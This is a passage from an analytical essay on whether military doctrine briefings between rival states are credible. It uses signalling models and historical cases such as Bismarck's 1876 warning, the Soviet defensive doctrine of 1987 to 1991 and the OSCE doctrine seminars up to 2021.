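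An officer in the audience then asks a detailed question, such as who may approve a strike when the radio link fails, and how long the drone waits. Suppose a careful state always answers, while a careless one evades 40% of the time because it has no settled procedure to describe. Out of 100 states, half of them careful, all 50 careful states and 30 careless ones would answer. The representative answers, so the probability that the state is careful rises from 50% to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

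Later the rival observes an exercise in which drones circle without firing while their operators are out of contact. Suppose the rival is four times as likely to see this if the state is careful as if it is not. Odds of 50 to 30 become 200 to 30, and the rival's belief that the state is careful rises to about 87%. Most of the gain comes from the observation, but without the state's answer the belief would have reached only 80%.

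Secrecy makes the answer less informative. If careful states also refuse to answer 20% of the time, to protect a real procedure from an enemy, an answer raises the belief that a state is careful only to 57%, and a refusal lowers it only to 33%. Asking more questions helps if each one gives a careless state a separate chance to stumble. Three answers at the original rates would bring the belief to 82%. But a delegation that has rehearsed one false answer about a procedure has probably rehearsed the others, so the second and third answers would add much less.

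*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal. This is an argument for three weeks of briefings, as in 1990, rather than two days, as in 2021. However, the theorem concerns what is possible between perfectly rational players, so it cannot be used to predict how much generals would achieve in three weeks.

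### What makes a false statement expensive

The political scientist Robert Jervis divided evidence about other states into signals and indices. A signal, such as a press release about restraint, is a statement or gesture whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, so honest and dishonest states can both produce it. An index is evidence that observers think is too closely tied to the truth for a state to fake. The number of operators a state trains for each drone is closer to an index, if the state does not know that anyone is counting.

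The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a signal can be costly. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back, and it ties its hands when it makes a later change of course more costly. Some acts do both. Slantchev (2004) points out that a state that mobilises its army must pay for it whatever happens, but also improves its chances if war comes, which makes backing down less attractive.

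Fearon's categories suit threats better than reassurance. A state that spends heavily to show how much it cares about a dispute may well convince its rival, but the spending will not reassure that rival. Andrew Kydd studied reassurance between states that only want security and "greedy" ones that want to expand. On Kydd's account, a reassuring gesture has to carry a risk that a security-seeking state will accept and a greedy one will not, and expense alone does not guarantee that. Such a gesture usually leaves the state somewhat exposed. The standard example is the Soviet troop cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988.

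A speech at a briefing costs almost nothing to give, but it can constrain a state later to some extent. If a public record names the speaker and quotes the claim, later delegations can hold it against the government. The OSCE weakened this check in 2021, when its reports left most speakers from the floor unnamed. At home, a legislature that wrote the rules on autonomous weapons will notice if a general misdescribes them abroad. Allies who operate the same drones know how they behave, and may object to a false account that puts their own forces at risk. A government without a free press or an independent parliament faces less of this pressure. Even in democracies the penalty may be small. "A Penny, Not a Pound", a 2011 study by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, argues that leaders face little punishment at home for empty threats.

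Reputation can make private statements credible too. Anne Sartori argued that diplomats avoid bluffing because a state caught in one bluff is less likely to be believed in the next dispute. Trager thinks the historical record supports this, though other scholars doubt that states judge one another's credibility by past conduct.

A state suffers all these penalties only if someone discovers the lie. If a state gains 10 by lying about human control and would lose 50 if exposed, it benefits on average from lying as long as the chance of exposure is below one in five. Nobody can see a drone's targeting rules from the outside, so that chance may be low for years, until a drone fires without human control and investigators examine the incident.

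Even a modest cost of lying can make a statement more informative. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditional kinds of model. In one, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they say. In the other, talk is free. Briefings fall between the two, and Kartik found that when lying is costly, messages can carry more information than free talk allows. In a model of a small country that may be acquiring advanced weapons, Baliga and Sjöström similarly distinguished "soft" information, such as a leader's character, from "hard" information that a country can prove. A briefing on military AI would contain both kinds, such as the text of a signed directive (hard) and the claim that commanders follow it (soft).

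### Bismarck's private warning

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as politely as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought this had created a "new situation" between the two countries. Trager reports that Russia from then on expected Germany to support Austria. Kartsov, a Russian diplomat, credited Bismarck's warning with making Russia drop its thoughts of attacking Austria.

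Most theories of signalling would have predicted that the message would have no effect. Germany had spent nothing and moved no troops, and because the message was private, Bismarck could have backed down without facing an angry public. The wording was also so cautious that Germany had hardly staked its reputation on it.

Trager's explanation is that the message was dangerous to send. If Russia came to see Germany as an obstacle, it might look for other allies, arm, or stop supporting German aims elsewhere. Germany would have had no reason to run those risks if it did not much care about Austria. In Trager's bargaining model of this idea, a threatened state can give in, refuse, or prepare for conflict. Costless threats carry information in the model, and in simulations they make conflict less likely.

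The warning was still costless in the economists' sense. Trager compares a message that costs 100 dollars to send with a free one that leads the listener to take 100 dollars from the sender. The sender loses the same amount either way, but only the first message is a costly signal. The 1876 message was of the second kind, since any harm would have come from Russia's reaction to it.

This helps with only some of what states say at briefings. "Our army is only for defence" invites no reaction that the speaker would dislike, so Trager's mechanism gives nobody a reason to believe it. But if a state warns its rival that the air defences around its capital will fire on incoming missiles without waiting for human approval, the rival may plan ways to confuse the defences or build similar systems. The state has accepted that risk, probably to avoid having a pilot stray too close, so the rival has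 good reason to believe the warning.

Silence is harder to interpret than a statement. In Trager's model, wars can also begin because a determined state hides its determination. It expects a warning would only give the other side time to prepare, so it stays quiet and appears not to care. A delegation that says nothing alarming about its weapons may therefore have nothing alarming to report, or it may be withholding something.

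### What listeners go by

Real listeners follow none of these models closely. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how the United States judged Soviet intentions under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on whichever acts fitted their existing beliefs, while intelligence services counted weapons.

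Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. He gave weight to acts that required a large sacrifice from Moscow, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but also to acts that required little. When people on lists he had privately handed to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, Reagan took it as a sign that quiet diplomacy was working. By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds about Soviet aims. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until 1987, never did. He wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs.

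US intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, later than Reagan did. In late 1987 they still described Gorbachev's accommodating manner as a deception meant to win friends and buy time. Yarhi-Milo found that the agencies inferred Soviet intentions mainly from the country's arsenal. This reasoning was partly circular, because they had used assumptions about those intentions to estimate how large the arsenal would become.

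Disagreement had been just as wide a decade earlier. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter decided that Moscow could not be trusted and found its explanation insulting to his intelligence. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as a mainly defensive aberration. If two members of one government could read a full-scale invasion so differently, a state that gives something up to show restraint cannot assume that its rival will notice, let alone draw the intended conclusion.

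A doctrine briefing is poorly suited to informing either political leaders or intelligence analysts. Yarhi-Milo lists the contents of doctrinal manuals among the colourless evidence that leaders tend to neglect. Having a general present the material makes it more vivid, but the audience is other officers, and the president or prime minister gets a written summary. Intelligence analysts do study the summary, but they prefer evidence they can count. A briefing would suit them better if it linked its claims to numbers, such as how many weapons had passed a review, although they would still want to do the counting themselves.

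### The price of misplaced trust

A personal impression can persuade a leader even when it is wrong. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler and came away with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told the Cabinet he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Some sceptical ministers pointed to promises Hitler had already broken, and Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office had been warning since 1934 that Hitler's writings and speeches showed what he wanted. Chamberlain held to his view until German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. He then told the Cabinet that no assurance from the Nazi leaders could be relied on.

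Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler an insincere dove, the aggressive type in their model that talks peace so it can arm unopposed. In 1935 Germany signed an agreement limiting its fleet to 35% of Britain's. The British could not easily judge German strength, but thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk. In 1940 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was better armed than they were.

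Baliga and Sjöström prove that, in their model, any talk that makes an arms race less than certain must also let aggressive states sometimes arm against peaceful ones. Preventing this would require aggressive states to identify themselves, which would be against their interests. If aggressive states are rare, ordinary states still benefit from talk on average, though a state that faces an aggressive one can still be harmed.

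How far a state should act on a briefing therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, the rival was 87% confident in human control after an answered question and an exercise. Relaxing its guard is then worthwhile only if the harm from being wrong would be less than about seven times the benefit of being right. After the answer alone, when confidence is 62.5%, the limit is less than twice the benefit. A general staff at 87% could reasonably end a night alert that it can restore within the hour, but it should not disband the air-defence regiment, which would take years to rebuild if the briefing turned out to be false.

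## The Soviet "defensive doctrine", 1987 to 1991

On 29 May 1987 the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, meeting in Berlin, declared that their military doctrine was "strictly defensive" and that under present conditions no dispute could justify the use of force. They also proposed that experts from the two alliances meet to compare doctrines. Soviet officers spent much of the next three years explaining the declaration to Americans and Europeans. These are the best-documented doctrine briefings between rivals, because records survive of what Soviet generals privately told their allies and the Americans, and because the forces they described changed enormously within four years.

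### An old word

In July 1987 Yazov, who had just become defence minister, put the prevention of war first in a definition of doctrine that Kipp quotes. Earlier definitions had been about preparing for war and fighting it, so this was a real change in what Soviet officers wrote. But the declaration did not immediately remove any tanks or move any of the divisions facing NATO.

William Scott, a retired US Air Force colonel who had twice been an attaché in Moscow, thought that even the "defensive" wording was old. He wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in March 1988 that a 1971 Soviet officers' handbook had called the doctrine "offensive in character". A book from the Soviet Academy of Sciences had said much the same in its first edition, but the second, published after the 1981 party congress, changed the word to "defensive". Soviet textbooks continued to teach strategic offensives. A 1987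 book for officers explained the contradiction by saying that only the political side of the doctrine was defensive. Scott concluded that the new openness was mostly "for show", and noted that foreigners had recently lost access to two Soviet military journals.

Other Western observers were more hopeful and waited to see whether action would follow, but they had trouble working out what to expect because Soviet speakers disagreed. Andrei Kokoshin, a civilian analyst, said that the army would repel an attack mainly by defensive operations. Yazov wrote that it was "impossible to destroy an aggressor by defense alone", and that after stopping an attack Soviet forces must mount a decisive offensive. The model was the battle of Kursk in July 1943, when the Red Army let the Germans wear themselves out against prepared defences and then attacked. An army equipped to counter-attack deep into enemy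 territory can also invade it, and Kipp thought this model could not calm NATO, given the Pact's superiority in conventional forces.

Soviet officers also had a purely military reason to take defence more seriously. Kipp traced the discussion of defence in their journals back to 1979. By the mid-1980s, some officers expected long-range precision weapons to let a defender break up an attack before it reached the front line. One general wanted the army to be able to respond to aggression with an immediate massed strike on the attacker's reserves. Kipp observed that under such a plan, the switch from defence to counter-offensive could be almost instantaneous. A general staff could therefore adopt a more defensive doctrine because defence had become more effective, whatever its government intended.

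Western officers could at least check what the Soviet army did on exercises. At Stockholm in 1986, the CSCE states had agreed that any of them could inspect military activities on another's territory and that the host could not refuse. American officers first used this right at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, three months after the declaration. Kipp called the Soviet acceptance of such verification a profound break with the past. But the Soviets had accepted it before the declaration, and inspectors could confirm the size of an exercise more easily than they could learn what war the General Staff was planning.

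### Bern and New York

Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, visited the Pentagon in December 1987, during Gorbachev's Washington summit with Reagan. In March 1988 Yazov and the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, held three days of talks in Bern, the first formal meeting between the two countries' defense chiefs. The Los Angeles Times' *Carlucci Hails 1st Talks With Soviet Minister* (1988) reports that Carlucci could think of nothing more important to discuss than "our motives" and doctrine, and that he called the meeting the beginning of a process and not a negotiation. The agenda also included Afghanistan, arms control and dangerous encounters between US and Soviet forces. Carlucci intended to ask for an apology for the death of Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer whom a Soviet sentry had shot in East Germany in 1985.

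A month later Akhromeyev told the Polish officers that NATO meant to expand its preparations for war and to compensate for the missiles it was giving up under the new treaty on intermediate-range weapons. He said the talks between Yazov and Carlucci had confirmed this. He had reasons to say so to an allied army whose main purpose was to face NATO, and he may have been less alarmed than he sounded. But there is no sign in his lecture that the talks had eased Soviet fears.

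The lecture is also a useful check on what Soviet officers were telling Americans. Akhromeyev told the Poles that Soviet forces would spend half of their training time in 1988 on defence. He detailed how deep each defensive belt should be, and complained that under the existing arrangement nobody had the troops to hold the second one. But he also said that defence did not mean passivity, and that once at war, Soviet forces would go over to "vigorous, decisive, offensive operations". The counter-attack would probably end once they had taken the frontier and stabilised the situation, although he mentioned further operations if circumstances suited.

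In July 1988 Akhromeyev toured the United States as the guest of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. Edward Rowny, the Reagan administration's adviser on arms control, recorded the questions and answers in *Akhromeyev Visit* (1988), a memorandum that the US government later declassified. He listed Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, first among its recipients.

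Someone asked what the Soviet army was doing differently in its exercises. Akhromeyev said it was trying to use counter-offensives to give the politicians 20 days to reach a settlement. Asked whether the counter-attacks would be limited to conventional forces, he replied, "We will resort to whatever force is necessary." Rowny noted that this was ominous. Akhromeyev avoided answering questions about the share of Soviet national income spent on defence and about civilian control of the military. He told the audience to "be patient" and not to expect cuts in the short run, but said they would come later. The audience gave him a standing ovation. Rowny thought the speech skilful, but "long on generalities and short on specifics".

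Some of what Akhromeyev said was specific enough to test. He conceded that the Warsaw Pact had more tanks and artillery than NATO, which Soviet spokesmen had long been reluctant to admit. When someone asked what the Soviet Union had learned in Afghanistan, he said only that its troops would be out by 1 February 1989, a claim his audience could check within months. The last of them left on 15 February.

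Rowny also spoke privately to General Nikolai Chervov, the General Staff's arms-control specialist. Chervov explained that the aim of the 20 days was "to play to a tie". Soviet forces would counter-attack hard enough to stop NATO but would try not to give it an excuse to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the Polish officers had heard in April. Soviet generals seem to have told their allies and the Americans much the same thing, at least about the counter-offensive. Their frankness was not very reassuring, however, because they were describing a plan to attack.

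### "Only vague ideas"

At the end of the conversation Chervov said, "We in the USSR have to work harder on our defensive doctrine." He added that so far they had "only vague ideas about it". The Pact had declared its doctrine strictly defensive fourteen months earlier.

A sceptic could take this as proof that the declaration had been empty. The Pact's leaders had announced a doctrine before their soldiers had worked out what it would require, and had publicly claimed that their armies already followed it. On that reading, Americans could have ignored the declaration until July 1988 without missing anything.

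But the remark counts against the suspicion, common among Western sceptics, that the new doctrine was a planned deception. An officer running a deception would have had a story prepared, and would hardly have volunteered to an American official that there wasn't one. "Vague" was also an exaggeration. The training hours and defensive belts in Akhromeyev's lecture show that the General Staff had begun to turn the slogan into instructions, although it had not yet rewritten the combat manual. Gorbachev and his advisers most likely adopted the slogan for political reasons and left the army to work out what it meant.

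It is harder to establish whether the slogan then constrained Soviet policy. Once the Pact had called its doctrine defensive, anyone could ask why it needed so many tanks in East Germany, and a Soviet leader who wanted to remove them could answer objections from his own generals by quoting the doctrine. The cuts that followed fit the slogan closely, but Gorbachev also needed money for his economic reforms and might have made the same cuts without the slogan. In July, Chervov and Akhromeyev gave no hint of the cuts. Chervov told Rowny that the military's share of the economy would not fall after the withdrawal from Afghanistan, because closing the technological gap with the West would be expensive.

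### What became visible

On 7 December 1988, five months after Akhromeyev had advised patience, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. It would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, including six tank divisions, which it would disband. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units. An army holding a defensive line has little use for equipment that carries tanks across rivers, so withdrawing it was better evidence of Soviet plans than withdrawing the same number of trucks.

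Americans who relied on Akhromeyev's briefing would have underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would change. Sceptics of such briefings usually worry about the opposite error. A general can only brief on policy he knows about and agrees with, and Akhromeyev gave up his post as chief of the General Staff at the time of the announcement.

Western governments could check Gorbachev's cuts for themselves by counting the divisions that left and the tanks that remained. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria also announced reductions. Exercises shrank too. On 5 February 1990, the day the first Vienna seminar closed, Soviet forces in East Germany began an exercise they had announced in advance, with up to 15,900 Soviet soldiers and only 400 East Germans, according to a report that JPRS translated.

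In November 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Pact had far more than that, so it had to make most of the cuts. But before signing, the Soviet army moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This left Soviet intentions unclear, because the army might have wanted to keep the tanks for later use or might simply have been unable to scrap so many in time.

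### The chiefs of staff in Vienna

By the time the 35 chiefs of staff met in January 1990, the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen or were losing power. Powell, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the first American presentation. Marlin Fitzwater, the White House press secretary, described Powell's presence as evidence of a commitment "not just to security but to openness". On the second day, Powell had lunch with the heads of several Warsaw Pact delegations. Moiseyev, who had succeeded Akhromeyev, met the other Pact chiefs at the start of the seminar, and they agreed to speak frankly. They did so separately, and the smaller states no longer recited a common text. Reports translated in two JPRS issues, published two weeks apart, give an idea of how far they differed.

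| State | What its officers said about doctrine | Figures they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | It was making its army less able to attack | Tank divisions reduced from three tank regiments to two; front-line forces kept ready for combat cut to a third |
| East Germany | Its army would hold ground near the border against an enemy two or three times stronger | 2,542 tanks left after a cut of 600; minimum manning of units down from 80% to 50% |
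| Hungary | It no longer defined its enemies by ideology | Troops from 106,000 to 75,000; tanks from 1,400 to 800 |
| Poland | It had dropped its plan to carry a war onto enemy territory | None reported |
| Bulgaria | It had no enemies and no territorial claims | Military spending in 1989 down 8.4% (from an interview just before the seminar) |
| Romania | It trained to repel a larger and better-equipped enemy | None reported |

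Some of this was new to the West. Major General Hans-Werner Deim gave details of the East German army's structure that his government had never published, and listed all of its tanks. He said there were 5,800 Soviet tanks in the country. His total for the two armies was over 8,300, which he expected to fall to between 6,000 and 6,500 by the end of the year. Günter Bühring, who led the East German delegation, said that Western participants had been "perplexed" by how openly the Pact's officers described their forces and budgets. Bühring was praising his own side, but the figures were precise enough for Western intelligence services to compare with their own estimates.

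Figures also let a careful listener notice discrepancies and ask about them. Lieutenant General László Borsits, Hungary's chief of staff, said that his army was getting rid of 47% of its tanks and 40% of its fighter aircraft. A few days later his deputy, Jozsef Biro, gave totals that work out to 43% of the tanks and 29% of the aircraft. The two men may have been counting from different starting dates or including different aircraft.

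General Jerzy Szumski told the seminar that until the start of the 1980s Poland had planned to repel an attack and then quickly carry the fighting onto the enemy's territory, but that it would now fight only inside the borders of Poland and its allies. Yet in April 1988 Akhromeyev had told Polish officers, including their chief of staff, Józef Użycki, that given their army's place in the Pact's plans, it should probably prepare for both defensive and offensive operations. Użycki presented Poland's defensive doctrine in Vienna in January 1990. The two accounts are consistent if the offensive was to stop at the border between the alliances. If it was not, Szumski dated the change too early. Western officers at the seminar had no copy of Akhromeyev's lecture, so they could not have raised the point.

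Bulgaria's statements were easier to compare because its officials had made some of them in public. General Khristo Dobrev, its chief of staff, told a newspaper before leaving for Vienna that Bulgaria regarded no state as an enemy. Four days later, on the eve of the seminar, the defence minister told parliament that NATO's doctrine did not exclude a sudden attack or the first use of nuclear weapons, and reminded deputies that neighbouring Turkey had the second-largest army in NATO. A government can fear a neighbour without calling it an enemy, but a Turkish listener would have learned more about Bulgaria's fears from the minister's speech than from the doctrine.

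Western officers asked Borsits many questions about what made Hungary's doctrine defensive. He gave a political reason, that Hungary no longer had an ideological picture of the enemy, and cited his list of cuts. French journalists asked whether Hungary was adopting France's policy of defence in every direction, and he said yes, even though Hungary belonged to the Warsaw Pact and "every direction" included the east. Others asked whether Hungary had cleared its requests for a Soviet withdrawal with anyone, and Borsits said the requests were Hungary's own initiative.

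His deputy, Biro, told the seminar just as directly that Hungary could not afford an army of its present size. Pay and upkeep took 90% of the military budget, which left so little for equipment that the army had to keep tanks 20 to 25 years old. This explanation is more convincing than a declaration of peaceful intent, because few general staffs that expected to fight would want their rivals to know about such weaknesses.

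The smaller states also used the seminar to deal with Moscow. Borsits asked Moiseyev to open talks that month on the final withdrawal of Soviet troops from Hungary, and Moiseyev promised to pass on the request. The talks began in Budapest on 1 February, but the two prime ministers had already agreed to hold them, so the conversation in Vienna probably made little difference. It did show Western officers how far the Pact had broken down as an alliance, which mattered more to NATO's security than the wording of any doctrine.

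Soviet proposals still met suspicion. Around this time Moiseyev offered to withdraw the Soviet army from East Germany if all allied forces left West Germany. Lothar Rühl, a commentator for the newspaper *Die Welt*, dismissed the offer as an attempt to break up NATO's military organisation while the Soviet Union's own alliance was falling apart.

At the closing press conference, delegates from both alliances praised the seminar's openness and said it had helped dispel feelings of threat. The Czechoslovak ambassador, Ladislav Balcar, said more cautiously that it would take time to assess the results. Lachowski judged that the seminar had come too early for some East European states to have really changed their doctrines, although they had turned away from counter-attack strategies and shown how divided the Pact was. Czechoslovakia, for example, had sent its chief of staff to explain a doctrine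 its government had not yet approved.

### October 1991

By the time the second seminar opened on 8 October 1991, the Warsaw Pact's members had dissolved it, in July, and the last Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia, in June. Yazov was in prison for his part in the failed August coup against Gorbachev, and Akhromeyev had killed himself after it collapsed. Anyone who trusted the Soviet Union's peaceful intentions because of these two men had relied on officers who sided with an attempt to overthrow the government they spoke for.

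According to Lachowski, the delegates now agreed that offensive doctrines were neither desirable nor effective, that openness had become a normal part of military affairs, and that they all faced smaller budgets and base closures. Every delegation except the Soviet one thought that NATO still mattered to European security. But they could not say how to define defensive activities or how to reorganise an army around them. More than four years after the Pact had called its doctrine strictly defensive, there was still no agreed way to tell whether a doctrine was.

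An old dispute over naval forces continued. In New York, Akhromeyev had several times brought up the American aircraft carriers and naval bases that he said surrounded the Soviet Union. Before the second seminar, the Soviet Union proposed a separate one on naval doctrine, and the United States refused. American officers had questioned Soviet generals about the forces that frightened NATO, but their government was less willing to have its own navy, the force that most worried Moscow, examined in the same way.

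### What changed Western minds

The briefings and the cuts both came before most Western governments stopped fearing a Soviet attack, so either might have persuaded them. The Vienna seminar, however, probably came too late to have contributed much. US intelligence agencies had revised their view of Soviet aims by the middle of 1989, at least six months before the chiefs of staff met. In October 1989 Wang Haihan, writing in a Beijing journal, reported that West Europeans already believed the Soviet Union had no military ambitions, and put this down to its troop cuts and concessions at arms talks. Ten days before the seminar Elmar Schmähling, a West German admiral, said that nobody expected a surprise attack any longer because the Pact was "politically incapable of action". Schmähling was well outside the mainstream of the West German military and lost his post soon afterwards, but others shared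 his view on this point.

The reasons officials gave support the same conclusion. While the seminar was in progress, the East German newspaper *Neues Deutschland* reported that William Webster, the director of the CIA, thought the threat to Western Europe had lessened and would probably lessen further. Webster attributed this to political change in the Pact's member states and to the Soviet Union's unilateral troop cuts. On 31 January President Bush proposed a ceiling of 195,000 American and 195,000 Soviet troops in Central and Eastern Europe, down from the 275,000 he had suggested the previous May. White House officials told *Le Monde* that events in Eastern Europe had moved faster than the negotiations. None of them is reported to have mentioned anything a Soviet general had said in Vienna. Officials might not mention a seminar that had influenced them, so their silence is weaker evidence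 than the dates.

The talks of 1988 are harder to judge, because they came before the cuts. Reagan had changed his mind about Soviet aims by the middle of that year, but there is little sign that doctrine influenced him much. Rowny, who questioned Akhromeyev and Chervov in person, was unimpressed. *Neues Deutschland* reported in January 1990 that he found even the Soviet troop cuts alarming, because they increased the pressure on Washington to make its own.

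Soviet texts had called the doctrine "defensive" since 1981, but NATO's fears hardly changed for most of the decade. They faded after December 1988, when the withdrawal of tank divisions accompanied the claim. The word alone therefore cannot explain the change. This is only a rough test of the doctrine's own effect, because from 1987 Soviet officers repeated the claim far more often and in person, and because the revolutions of 1989 soon followed the cuts. But the US agencies changed their assessment before the Berlin Wall fell, which suggests that the cuts and Gorbachev's other policies had a substantial effect before the Pact collapsed. Lachowski credits the CFE Treaty mainly to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but allows that confidence-building measures may have been a catalyst.

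The briefings still had some use, because a rival can misread cuts too, as Americans had misread Khrushchev's. In 1990 the explanations matched the cuts. An analyst who saw tanks leaving a Hungarian base could compare this with Biro's account of an army that his country could not afford, and conclude that the tanks were unlikely to come back.

The briefings may also have influenced the people who gave them. Chervov told Rowny that the American tour had "caused the scales to drop off the eyes" of the senior officers who came with Akhromeyev. Kipp quotes Akhromeyev as saying that the General Staff had modified its strategy to address Western concerns, and the tanks and river-crossing units that Gorbachev withdrew were among the forces that NATO most feared. Soviet planners already knew that NATO feared tanks, however, and they were also hearing Western worries through unofficial channels. *Joint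 US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reductions in Europe* (Conetta, 1989) reports on one such meeting, where specialists from the two countries discussed force cuts in September 1988, less than three months before Gorbachev's speech. This evidence doesn't prove that foreign questions shaped the cuts, but it is a reason to look for a briefing's effects in the speaker's later decisions as well as in the listener's beliefs.

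## What became of the exchange after the Cold War

At the 1990 seminar in Vienna, most of the Warsaw Pact generals were describing armies that their own governments were cutting, and they wanted to reassure their audience. Later seminars lacked those advantages. The exchange continued through years when few Europeans expected a major war, and it went on after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. It appears to have stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

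### From invasion to peacekeeping

From 1998 the seminars gradually moved away from their original question of whether one European army might attack another. They took up military reform, then "new risks" such as terrorism, then technology. According to *From crisis to strategy*, a policy brief on the OSCE (Graef, 2025), European forces also turned from defending territory to multinational missions abroad, and their exercises became rarer and much smaller. Doctrine for peacekeeping abroad frightens few neighbours, so officers could discuss it comfortably, but they learned little from it about what they might have to fear from one another.

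Lachowski records a concern from these years that confidence-building measures had come to exist in order to perpetuate themselves. Brigadier General Wolfgang Wosolsobe, Austria's defence policy director, later recalled in a speech that for some years mutual understanding between armed forces had seemed accomplished, or at least no longer a major problem. His speech appears in the Austrian Federal Ministry of Defence and Sports' *Promoting Military Stability and Security* (2017), a collection of papers from that year's talks.

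Wosolsobe dated the first signs of trouble to the mid-2000s. According to the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007, citing American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania. It fought a war with Georgia in 2008. Yet in 2011 an American general was still using the seminar to explain how his army had adapted to fighting insurgents, which was of little use to a government that had begun to worry about its neighbour again.

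### After Crimea

NATO suspended practical co-operation with Russia in 2014, but the seminar still took place in February 2016, and a Russian lieutenant general attended and answered questions, though curtly. The exchange could therefore survive one participant seizing another's territory. The dispute also brought the seminar back to its original subject, military doctrine. Sweden's chief of defence staff, for example, explained how a changed strategic environment had led his country to revise its doctrine.

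Participants concluded that five years between meetings was too long, and the Dutch chair drew up options for meeting more often. In December 2016 the OSCE's foreign ministers, meeting in Hamburg, launched the Structured Dialogue, a series of informal talks on security risks, mandated by all 57 states.

Meanwhile the binding rules barely changed. States are supposed to reissue the Vienna Document every five years, but Russia has blocked an update since 2016, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. By Graef's count, delegations have proposed more than 100 amendments since 2011 and agreed on four minor ones. Governments could still agree to talk more, probably because talking committed them to less than new transparency rules would.

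### Different threats

Austria, which chaired the OSCE in 2017, hosted the first Intersessional Dialogue on Military Doctrines that May, at its National Defence Academy in Vienna. Russia was chairing the Forum for Security Co-operation, and its representative helped open the meeting. Wosolsobe argued there that doctrine was a good place to begin, because it describes the threats a state believes it faces and how that belief shapes its forces. Peer Lange had proposed something similar during the Cold War.

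The Austrian concept paper separated dangers that affected everyone, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, from European disputes that had "created new rifts". The disputes it listed were about political intentions, changes to agreed norms, and new force structures and patterns of exercises.

Even two EU members outside NATO, Sweden and Austria, assessed threats differently. Brigadier General Michael Claesson of Sweden said northern Europe would remain an area of possible confrontation. Sweden was returning to territorial defence and planning against a combination of conventional forces, long-range weapons and subversion. The Austrian speaker on the same panel, Brigadier General Philipp Eder, described a country surrounded by NATO members and neutrals, with a "ring of fire" further out. The risks he listed included failed states, terrorism, attacks on infrastructure and illegal migration, and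 for several of these the army's job was to help the police. Geography explains most of the difference. A listener could learn from the two talks why Sweden was preparing its army for a war at home and Austria was not.

The disagreement between Russia and NATO was more important, since Sweden and Austria do not fear each other, but the published record of it is limited. Austria printed only the talks whose speakers consented, so the collection leaves out those of Pavel Zolotarev, a retired Russian major general, Lucas Kunce, an American major, and Andrew Budd, who spoke for NATO. The people in the room heard all three talks, but nobody else can compare what Zolotarev said with what Russia did later.

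The Structured Dialogue began in April 2017 under a German ambassador, Eberhard Pohl. In its first two years, according to Graef, it gave states a place to discuss doctrines and threats when they could not agree to do so in the Forum. States also planned to map one another's force postures and exercises, which would have given them evidence to compare with what was said. But they disagreed about what the mandate covered. Some wanted to include general principles of conduct and hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with means such as disinformation. Russia and Belarus wanted to discuss only future arms control and confidence-building measures. Interest faded, and then the pandemic stopped in-person meetings.

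### The generals who stayed away

The Russian defence ministry turned down the American chair's invitation to the eighth seminar, held in February 2021. It was the first seminar without a high-level Russian military delegation. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, attended by video link instead. The Moscow Times' *Russia Snubs European Security Panel in 30-Year First* quotes Gavrilov as saying that the ministry thought it "inappropriate" to take part because of exercises and reconnaissance flights on the Russian border.

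Gavrilov also objected to NATO battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states, US bomber flights and changes in American nuclear doctrine, according to the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein's *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar* (2021). Russia had complained, she reported, that participants used the seminars for "monologues of an anti-Russian nature" and that the agenda increasingly strayed beyond doctrine into cyber threats, disinformation and artificial intelligence.

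Western replies were mild. A spokeswoman for US European Command said that each nation could decide whether to attend, but that the benefits of attending far outweighed those of staying away. Sweden, which then chaired the OSCE, said it would have welcomed a high-level Russian delegation. An unnamed OSCE official said that Russia had missed an opportunity to air its concerns. This is hard to dispute, since General Tod Wolters, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, was one of the speakers. Graef told Liechtenstein that Russia's absence was a "carefully prepared political signal".

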